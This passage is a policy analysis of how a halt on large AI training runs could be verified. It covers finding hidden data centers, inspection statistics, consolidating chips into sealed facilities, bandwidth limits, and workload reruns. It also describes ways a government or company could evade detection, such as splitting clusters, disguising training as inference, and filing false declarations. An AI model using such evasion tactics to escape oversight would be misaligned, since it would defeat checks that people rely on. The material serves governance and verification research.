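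Epoch AI finds large data centers through news, satellite images and earlier research, then studies permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that it may miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have significant computing power. A government could probably find more of these smaller sites in its own country because it can also use confidential records.

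Intercepting internet traffic would probably add little, because chips training a model exchange most of their data inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even underground, but they have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

### Electrical load

Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can also draw a steady 10 megawatts, so a load like that does not identify an AI data center. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the possible sites include millions of ordinary US businesses. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as no help in finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer.

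Parshall (2026) is more optimistic. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall examines whether US utilities could find clusters of 16 H100s that were secretly training one model together over the internet. The study covers clusters with their own electricity meters and clusters that share a larger business's meter. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings and excludes sites that generate their own power.

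With servers and cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so a utility would easily notice them in a home. Among businesses, the main clue is the daily pattern of power use, which Parshall measures with the load factor (average demand divided by peak demand). The load factor is about 0.5 for a typical business, which uses less power at night, and close to 1 for a cluster that trains around the clock. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 suspicious buildings to visit.

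Utilities have already used electricity data to help find cannabis growers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, which is about a seventh of what 16 H100s need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over this. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and the utility BC Hydro cut theft by more than 80%, mostly with smart meters. It also compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, but this method detects only power that nobody pays for.

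A cluster on a larger business's meter would be much harder to find, because the business would pay for its electricity. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a cluster only if it used at least 20% of the host's power. On that assumption, the utility would not notice 16 H100s at a site with an average load of at least 128 kilowatts, and the US has about 235,000 such sites.

The 20% rule somewhat overstates what inspectors can detect. Parshall tested a simple version of it by adding simulated clusters to the records of 804 real meters and flagging any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% for six months. This test missed 17% to 26% of the clusters that should be detectable under the rule. A better test might miss fewer, but newer chips will make detection harder. A Blackwell server as fast as 18 H100s needs only about 18 kilowatts, including cooling.

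### How many random inspections it would take

Inspectors could visit some of the 235,000 possible hosts at random. Parshall estimates that a secret project would need about 130 clusters of 16 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. The number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one follows in four steps:

1. If inspectors visit a share p of the candidate sites, each hidden cluster escapes with probability 1 − p.
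2. All 130 escape with probability (1 − p)¹³⁰.
3. Setting this to 0.05 makes 1 − p the 130th root of 0.05, or 0.977, so p is about 2.28%.
4. Multiplying 2.28% by 235,000 gives about 5,400 visits over two years, or 2,700 a year.

About 20,000 visits over two years would be enough, even if inspectors recognized a hidden cluster only half the time and the electricity screening was no better than Parshall's simple test. By comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

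Catching a larger project takes fewer visits, because it has more clusters to find. The last row of the table extends Parshall's method to the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, using their estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

| Size of the secret training run | Clusters of 16 H100s | Random visits over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,300 | 540 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 | 5,400 |
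| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 48,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 223,000 |

Random inspections are therefore an impractical way to catch the smallest run that the draft prohibits. To have a 95% chance of finding a single cluster, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the candidates, which would take nearly four times as many visits a year as OSHA makes. The draft already allows much of this risk, because someone who owns only 16 H100s does not have to declare them.

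Inspections would also be slow. If splitting up the work did not reduce efficiency, 130 clusters could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days, while inspectors would need two years to have a 95% chance of finding one. Under a strict limit, random visits would mainly be a deterrent. Parshall uses the standard result from inspection theory that cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If that chance is 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. A company whose executives could go to prison would probably not take that risk, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide a war might.

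MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors who find one cluster may also find evidence linking it to the rest of the network, though it concedes that an evader could make this difficult. Overall, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That seems reasonable for a network of hundreds of clusters in a country that lets inspectors read its meters, but less reasonable for a few clusters or for a network that a government protects.

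### Purchases, staff and whistleblowers

Anyone building a cluster has to buy servers, network equipment and usually cooling. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests searching procurement records for signs of secret data centers, much as banks search transactions for money laundering. Its author's acquaintances in Ukraine have built a tool that searches government purchases to estimate the country's computing capacity. But public records cover only some buyers, and C4ADS's search of Chinese records seems to have missed nearly all the smuggled chips. Police can also monitor dealers and repair shops or pose as buyers and sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues consider these methods most useful for finding clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer.

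A secret project also needs people, any of whom could report it. Parshall estimates that a technician would have to visit each 16-chip cluster about once a year. 130 clusters would therefore need one or two full-time technicians, and someone at each host business would probably know about the equipment too. Suppose that 130 people knew and that each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one would report it within two years is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or 93%. If only ten people knew, the chance would be 18%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows that splitting a project among many hosts makes it harder to keep secret.

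Scher and colleagues' draft would require governments to protect whistleblowers' identities and offer them and their families asylum and safe travel. They expect some people on secret projects to fear superintelligence themselves, and they suggest that national leaders call reporting a patriotic or humanitarian duty. They also discuss paying whistleblowers but warn that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect. The asylum offer has some precedent in a 1992 US law that provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet and Baltic scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

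### Whether to track chips or data centers

Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than data centers, which proposals for controlling AI hardware often focus on. One reason is that a government could divide a large training run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect a government could hide that. They think a government would be willing to divide the work even if doing so raised its cost by 30%.

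Their other arguments are about efficiency. More than 80% of data centers' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors checking every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time at irrelevant sites, some of which run classified government networks. Chips also come from fewer than 20 important factories, though this helps little with chips already sold.

If nobody knows who has an existing chip, inspectors may have to search for the building it is in. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but they say that tracking data centers may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. To find missing chips, inspectors could start with the last known buyers and use satellite images and electricity data to decide which of their buildings to visit.

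### When the state is hiding the chips

A government looking for chips that a company has hidden can demand the company's records, read its meters, question its employees and search its buildings. If the government itself is hiding the chips, it controls the police and can falsify the electricity data, so Parshall's results no longer apply. It may also have military sites with their own power supply.

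Scher and colleagues rate detection methods separately for these two situations. In the table, "strong" means they consider a method very useful, and "weak" means it helps but inspectors cannot rely on it. The numbers are cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

| Method | Government searching its own country | Countries checking each other |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong at 10,000 or more, weak at 1,000 | Strong at 10,000 or more, weak at 1,000 |
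| Power monitoring | Weak at 10,000 or more | Strong at 10,000 or more |
| Sales records | Strong at 1,000 or more, weak at 16 and 100 | Strong at all sizes from 16 |
| Interviews and informants | Strong at 100 or more, weak at 16 | Weak at all sizes from 16 |
| Whistleblowers | Weak at all sizes from 16 | Strong at all sizes from 16 |
| Sting operations | Strong at 16 and 100 | Not useful |

These ratings are judgments rather than test results. The domestic rating for power monitoring looks too low if Parshall is right. The international ratings for sales records may be too high for small clusters, because a government hiding chips could buy them through resellers or take them from a local factory whose records it controls.

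Scher and colleagues expect authorities within a country to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect finding the remaining clusters above 16 to take two years.

Governments would also have to decide how much to trust a search that finds nothing. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a secret site with 50,000 H100-equivalents, and that they would find such a site 80% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If they would find it only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. Officials who think a single secret project could be catastrophic may consider either number too high.

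China would have the same problem on a larger scale. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, so hiding 1% of the chips on its territory would leave it with nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The same share in China would be about 40,000. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on checking for themselves, so their draft lets each run its own intelligence effort and requires the agreement's technical body to share everything it learns with both.

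### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another country's request. Under the draft, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials from another member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day would probably be too short to empty a site with 10,000 H100s, which fill about 1,250 servers, but long enough to remove two servers if nobody was watching yet. Both the requesting country and the host country would have to approve the inspectors.

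Each inspection would also need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would increase suspicion and could lead to sanctions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this part of the draft, a country cannot veto an inspection of itself, and stopping one takes a three-quarters vote of the convention's council. Still, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

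The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors chose sites at random, 40 visits over two years would have only about a 2% chance of finding one of Parshall's 130 clusters. With good intelligence, 20 visits could be enough. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden site, together they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors can therefore use the draft's challenge inspections to follow up leads, but the thousands of random visits in Parshall's calculation would have to be made by domestic inspectors or under a separate agreement.

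The number of inspections could be as hard to negotiate as it was for nuclear tests. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept two or three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from technical experts, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

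## Moving chips into inspected facilities

Inspectors cannot constantly watch thousands of separate server rooms, so Scher and colleagues would gather nearly all AI chips into declared facilities. They consider this the only feasible option at present short of destroying the chips, because the chips' security features are so limited. Their draft is for a halt, but a permanent ban that let owners keep their chips would need similar arrangements.

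### Which chips would move

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would get seals, cameras and inspectors, and their chips would move only if nobody could secure the building. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities. Scher and colleagues do not say what should happen to clusters between 1,000 and 10,000.

The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body could order it to combine some of them.

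For owners of small clusters, the arrangement would resemble colocation, in which a customer puts its own servers in another company's building and pays for space, power and cooling.

Seals show whether someone has opened a rack or a door, and cameras show who did it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, so it has an average of about two cameras and 33 seals per facility.

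Data centers would be harder to seal because their staff constantly replace faulty parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Inspectors would have to record which chip came out and which went in for every replacement.

Inspectors would also have to search people leaving the site, because an H100 fits in a backpack. By contrast, under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors weighed, and sometimes X-rayed, vehicles leaving certain factories if they were big enough to carry a missile.

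### The schedule and the 120-day limit

The draft's appendix gives dates by which authorities should have found clusters of each size and be monitoring them. The table compares those dates with the time a cluster would need to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Date | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, smallest in the group | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, largest in the group |
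|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Under 3 hours at 100,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

The dates closely match the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need for a prohibited run, so that cluster could not finish one before monitoring began. Larger clusters could. For example, the owner of 900 H100s would need only 13 days and would have until day 100. A government could close this gap by requiring owners of more than 100 H100s to report in the first week and then either switch off their chips or keep detailed logs until inspectors arrived.

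The treaty text gives each country 120 days to both register and consolidate every covered cluster. Large data centers can easily meet this deadline because they only have to accept monitoring. The reporting schedule also fits, since the appendix expects owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. But the appendix describes clusters below 1,000 as still moving on day 100, which would leave 20 days to finish.

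The appendix and the treaty text conflict on clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The appendix allows about two years to find and monitor all of them, while the treaty text allows 120 days and makes no exception for clusters that authorities discover late. Under the treaty text, a country that found an undeclared 20-chip cluster on day 300 would already have broken the agreement, even if it had searched in good faith.

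One way to reconcile the two periods would be to apply the 120 days to clusters that owners report and the two years to the search for the rest. The text would be clearer with three separate deadlines: 120 days to report and seal a cluster, a later date to move it, and a fixed number of days to deal with any cluster found afterward.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving sites might need more capacity. They also mention a slower alternative that would start with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and reach those above 10,000 in the next 30. The slower schedule would give governments more time to hide chips.

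### How a university would move 200 chips

Suppose a university has 200 H100s in 25 servers in a basement. On day 20 of the agreement, it reports their address, serial numbers and network equipment to the national authority. Inspectors come on day 35 and read the serial numbers on the boards because Nvidia's cryptographic checks do not work on H100s. One serial number is missing from the sales records, but the university has a letter showing that the manufacturer replaced that board under warranty. The inspectors seal the racks and install a camera, and the servers keep running.

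The university chooses a commercial data center 200 kilometers away. The government gives notice on day 45, and the draft requires at least 14 days' notice of any transfer, so the servers can leave on day 59 at the earliest. The technical body must approve the move first, and either the United States or China can veto its decision. The notice period also normally prevents any cluster from moving before day 14, so the schedule's day-10 date can only refer to monitoring.

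On day 59, staff shut down the servers and encrypt the disks. Inspectors check the serial numbers again and seal the crates. The servers weigh about three tonnes and would fit in one truck. Their chips are worth about $5 million at August's resale prices, so an escort is sensible. Under the draft, inspectors may observe the transfer, and the technical body may require custody records. A useful record would list every chip and seal, and everyone who took charge of the crates would sign it.

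At the new site, inspectors check the seals and count the chips before the host signs for them. If a chip is missing, the record shows who last had it. Boards that fail to start go into a sealed store until inspectors can certify their destruction.

If installation and testing take two weeks, researchers can log in on day 73. They may also have to move their data. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about nine days, though the university could start the transfer before the shutdown.

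If the university had owned 200 A100s, they would have counted as only 63 H100-equivalents. The appendix would have allowed about two years to bring them under monitoring, but the treaty text would still have required moving them within 120 days.

### What would limit the pace

Suppose that 10,000 small clusters with an average of 100 H100s each, or 1 million chips in all, had to move. Moving 10,000 truckloads between day 14 and day 120 would take fewer than 100 trucks a day worldwide, so transport would not be the main problem. The receiving sites would need:

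- 1,000 to 1,600 megawatts of power. The lower figure uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, and the higher one uses Parshall's estimate of 26 kilowatts for 16.
- About 200,000 square meters of floor space, at 2,000 square meters for every 10,000 chips.
- 31,000 racks if each could power and cool four servers, or 125,000 if each could support only one. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which is all that many older racks can supply.

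Chinese chips would need more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts in November 2026, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents would need about 2,100 megawatts.

New buildings would not be ready in time. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that very large data centers take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The chips would therefore have to go into existing buildings, where a ban on large training runs could free some capacity. Switching off a sixth of the chips that the five leading American developers were using in December 2025 would free enough power for the 1 million chips that had to move. Staff would also have to take the switched-off chips out of their racks and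 store them under seal.

Cooling might rule out some of this space. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks use liquid cooling, while most H100 servers use air, so a hall designed for the newer racks may not be able to cool the older servers. This problem wouldn't affect most of Google's and Amazon's own chips because they are already in large data centers.

If each move took two inspectors four days, 10,000 moves would take 80,000 working days. Completing the moves between day 14 and day 120 would require about 1,100 inspectors, while spreading them over two years would require about 160. Large sites would need their own inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Placing two at each of 300 large data centers would take 600 people, and keeping two on duty at all times would take about 3,000.

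Monitoring could therefore start at the largest sites within days if trained inspectors were ready, but moving the small clusters would probably take several months to two years. Scher and colleagues recommend preparing the receiving sites and training staff before the agreement takes effect. Without that preparation, 120 days looks unrealistic.

Chips at medium-sized sites should probably stay where they are. Moving the chips from 2,000 sites with 3,000 H100-equivalents each would take about 6,000 megawatts of spare power, and each site is large enough to justify regular inspections.

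### Benefits and costs of concentrating chips

If each shared facility held 10,000 chips, the 10,000 small clusters would fit in 100 buildings. An organization the size of the IAEA could manage 100 sites, but 10,000 would be about 14 times as many as the IAEA monitors now. Consolidation would also make shutdown easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, which they regard as a reliable last resort if other monitoring fails. They found consolidation in only one of the eight proposals they compared, Scher and colleagues' draft. Plan A, the proposal for a managed slowdown, also includes it but was not among the eight.

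Putting chips in fewer sites also makes them easier to destroy. A fire or missile at a shared facility could destroy $260 million worth of H100s and stop the work of 100 owners at once. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips would be easier to disable if a country persistently broke the agreement, but that country's government would see this as a threat. But most computing power is already in large data centers, so moving another 2.5% of the stock would add little to a country's overall vulnerability, and the extra risk would fall mainly on the small owners.

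Owners would also depend on the host for access to their chips. A government that disliked a research group could pressure the host to disconnect the group, even though it still owned its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralized AI infrastructure for authoritarian purposes. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, and argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger to freedom. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies and let others verify the results, with no single global regulator.

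Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules with US controls on drugs such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. It also notes that US rules from January 2026 already make chip exporters check their customers' identities and physical security. The drug comparison works well for chip factories and cloud companies but less well for a professor who has to give up a server room, since pharmacies can keep their stock on their own premises. The government could reduce the harm to owners who must move their chips by letting them choose among several hosts and giving them a legal right to uninterrupted access for permitted work.

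Most users would face little lasting inconvenience, because a few extra milliseconds of delay hardly matter when training or running a language model. Exceptions include laboratories that connect chips directly to instruments and hospitals that cannot send patient records elsewhere. Each of these owners could keep two eight-chip H100 servers without exceeding the draft's limit of 16 chips, but the draft would need an explicit exception to its rule against splitting clusters.

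### Built-in monitoring as an alternative

Small clusters could stay where they are if their chips could prove what they were computing and resist tampering by their owners. The United Nations says governments could control the movement of hardware, modify its design, or do both. But existing chips cannot yet be modified well enough to make moving them unnecessary.

In 2024, Onni Aarne and other researchers estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a government secretly trying to cheat would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones might take only months. Scher and colleagues, who rely on these estimates, knew of no significant progress in 2025 and still expected the stronger mechanisms to take another two to five years, or until some time between 2027 and 2030. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips, or engineers would have to refit old ones. Scher and colleagues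 think refitting could take one to two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

Plan A's shorter estimate is for technology to monitor data centers. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander wrote in July 2026 that this technology was one to two years from being ready. Both countries would use it after moving the chips into audited sites, so they would still have to move the chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project behind Plan A, was still asking engineers to develop verification devices and kits that would restrict existing chips to inference.

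Nvidia's location checks do not show what a chip is computing, so they cannot replace inspections either. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a version of the pending US bill that would give the Commerce Department a year to study tamper prevention and ways to verify a chip's work. The department could then require such features within another two years, but only for chips covered by the export rules.

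Refitting old chips would also require physical access to them. Inspectors could refit the chips from small clusters when they arrived at the shared facilities, which would avoid thousands of separate visits. If the new equipment proved secure, some owners could later take their chips back.

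## What the inspected chips may be used for

Once chips are in declared facilities, inspectors know where they are but not what they are computing. The same H100 can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. A halt or a permanent ban that let owners keep using their chips would therefore need rules for their use and a way for inspectors to check compliance.

### Uses in order of difficulty

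The table starts with the uses that inspectors could approve most easily under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

| Use | What inspectors have to establish | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics, physics and engineering | That the work is not AI | Allowed |
| Weather, medical imaging and other narrow AI | That the model has a limited purpose | Allowed, with possible exemptions from the training limits |
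| Running models that predate the ban | That nobody is changing the model, and perhaps what users ask it to do | Allowed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | What the code and data are, and how large the run is | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Safety research | That the results will not also make AI more capable | Possible exemptions for safety evaluations |

Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, while AI training normally uses 16 bits or fewer. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A site that could use only 64-bit numbers would therefore be a poor place to train a model. The draft would allow such limits on precision, but existing chips have no tamper-proof way to enforce them, so inspectors would have to check the programs.

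Many narrow models are small enough to cause little difficulty. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast weather model on 32 TPUs for about four weeks. If the chips were busy half the time, training took roughly 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. But ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would have needed an exemption. Medical AI can be hard to classify. A program that only reads X-rays is clearly narrow, but a medical chatbot is often a general language model with some extra training.

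For a training run that needs approval, the developer would submit all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Safety research is harder to judge because the same result can make a model both safer and more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began largely as a way to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn them into successful products. During a temporary halt, governments would need safety research to help them decide when to lift the restrictions. Under a permanent ban, they would have less reason to allow it, except for research on models still in use.

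### Lists of allowed and banned uses

A list of banned uses costs little to administer, since owners can do anything not on it. But someone who invents a new training method can use it legally until officials ban it. Drug laws have had this problem. Chemists kept making slightly altered versions of banned drugs, so in 2016 the United Kingdom banned the supply of any psychoactive substance, with a few exemptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines.

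A list of allowed uses avoids that problem but blocks harmless new work until somebody approves it. The draft combines the two approaches. Training above 10²² FLOP may use only approved techniques, while smaller runs need no permission. Research is legal unless it falls into a restricted category, such as better training methods for general-purpose AI or more efficient AI chips. If inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

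The list of approved techniques also helps detect banned research. If a developer submits code with an unfamiliar method, Scher and colleagues would treat the method as evidence that somebody has done such research. A list of allowed uses works less well for running existing models, because nobody could list all the questions people may ask. The list would have to name the permitted models instead.

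### Recognizing training from the outside

Inspectors can measure a site's electricity use, heat and network traffic without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training keeps chips about 40% busy and inference about 20%. A cheater could slow the training down until it looked like inference. The training would then need only twice as long or twice as many chips, which a government might accept.

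In a proposed improvement to this test, an operator would briefly let inspectors see the code while an approved job was running. The inspectors would record the job's pattern of power use and traffic, then compare later readings with it. If a reading matched no approved pattern, they would ask to see the code again. A site that runs a few popular models would need only a few patterns. Researchers have identified computing jobs in this way, but not when the operator was trying to deceive them.

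Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals they compared would put inspectors on site. Five would limit the speed or delay of the links between chips, and three would rerun some of the work operators declare.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips at once. Each group has a copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, which are numbers used to update each parameter, and combine them so that all the copies stay the same.

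Each parameter has one gradient, which normally takes up two bytes. With a model of 100 billion parameters, each group has to send 200 gigabytes and receive 200 gigabytes at every step.

A group that is only running the model exchanges text with its users. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two bytes, so a 1,000-token reply is about two kilobytes. One training step moves as much data in each direction as nearly 100 million such replies.

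Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. Chips within a group would keep their fast links, but links between groups would be very slow. Their example uses groups of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that took about 6.2 seconds per training step.

| Traffic in and out of one group | Data per second in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
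| Training with much less communication | 13 megabytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Reading users' text at full speed | 85 kilobytes |

The second row accounts for better training methods. Experiments have shown that groups can exchange results about 100 times less often and that developers can compress the data about 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater could combine the two to reduce traffic 10,000-fold. Even then, an exchange that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours under the proposed limit, while text services could continue almost as before.

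Cameras would monitor a visible switch on the network equipment that changes the connection between fast and slow. The fast setting is necessary because loading Llama 3.1 over the slow connection would take 75 days. Operators might use the fast setting once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to monitor what was transferred while it was on. They would also have to make sure there were no hidden connections, perhaps by enclosing each group of chips in metal that blocks radio signals. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that all this would take less than two years to develop. The main advantage is that inspectors would not need to see the model, the code or anyone's data.

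Slow links between groups would stop a large site from using all its chips for one model, but they would not be enough for the draft agreement, because a single group can also train a model. A group of 128 H100s with fast internal links could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. One of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, which is as fast as about 180 H100s, could do so in 65 days. A group of 16 H100s would need two years, and would still have enough memory to run Llama 3.1, though less efficiently than a larger group. But like any uninspected cluster of that size, it could exceed the draft's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of existing models in 73 days. Inspectors would therefore need another way to check each group.

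Pictures and video are also a problem because they are much larger than text. At 125 kilobytes a second, a group of 128 H100s could send only 450 one-megabyte pictures an hour. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving some groups faster links and extra oversight for this work.

### Declared workloads and reruns

An operator could also keep a record of every job, including the program, the model, the input data, and the chips and time used. It would give inspectors a sealed copy of each record, as governments could do with register entries for military chips. The inspectors would choose some jobs at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results.

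If inspectors recheck 1% of the jobs, each false declaration has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The chance that 300 false declarations would all escape detection is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The number of false declarations a cheater needs depends on how much work each one covers. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours.

| Work covered by one declaration | False declarations needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance that all escape a 1% check |
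|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a day | 1,460 | Less than one in a million |
| 128 H100s for a day | 91 | 40% |
| 128 H100s for a week | 13 | 88% |

Inspectors should therefore require a separate declaration for each server and day, or for an even smaller unit. They could save time by repeating only a randomly chosen part of each selected job. Smaller violations would still be hard to catch. With a declaration for each server and day, someone who trained an existing model with 10²³ FLOP would escape detection 23% of the time, and someone who did an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP would escape 86% of the time.

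Rerunning a declared job can expose a false declaration but can't reveal a job that the operator never declared, so inspectors would have to account for the time when chips were supposedly idle. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 4% of them, or 0.4% at a site with 100,000 H100s. Repairs and restarts can take up more time than that, so inspectors would need their own power meters to confirm that chips reported as idle were not in use.

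The computers for the reruns could take years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart point out that each government might suspect the other, or a supplier, of putting hidden weaknesses in the hardware. Building the site in a neutral country would help only partly, since the chips would still come from the same few companies. Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences in results between runs even when no one cheats, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

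### Where the distinction weakens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The draft counts this as training, but producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation. The attempts may be ordinary text, which needs little bandwidth.

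The same problem arises when developers use one model to write training data for another. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing such data could account for most of the cost of future training, and slow links would then do little to prevent that training. Inspectors could check whether the output goes to many customers, as it does in a public service, or is kept, as it is in a training project. They could also compare the parameters of each running model with a registered copy to see whether anyone had changed them.

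Training methods that need less communication would make bandwidth limits less effective. Scher and Thiergart expect that authorities would have to tighten the limits over time, but they doubt training will ever generate as little traffic as text does. The draft would also ban research on training across scattered sites.

### Whether running existing models can advance AI research

Even if inspectors could always detect training, someone could still ask an existing model to invent a better training method. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being run, which made monitoring easier. They thought some models would need controls on inference too, including those able to automate much of AI development.

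There was already some evidence of AI speeding up its own development. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which existing Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It found a faster method for part of Gemini's training code, which cut total training time by 1%. The gain was small, but it came from running models without changing their parameters.

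Much stronger evidence has appeared since. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight unpublished AI research problems. Each model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 for at most 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computation. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

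These experiments would be very hard to detect with a system designed to find only large training runs. Forty hours on an H100 is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one-seventieth of the level at which the draft requires approval. Someone with 16 uninspected H100s could make about 3,500 such attempts a year. If the model that designed the experiments ran in a declared facility, inspectors could catch the project only by monitoring how people used that model.

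The tests were easier than real research in some ways, because they had clear scores and quick results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. They also found no idea with a completely new component in 540 of the models' submissions. This may not be much evidence of a difference between models and people, since none of the experts' submissions had one either.

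Models do worse when they have to make a discovery. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked them to find a training method as good as one they had not seen, which human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. When the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

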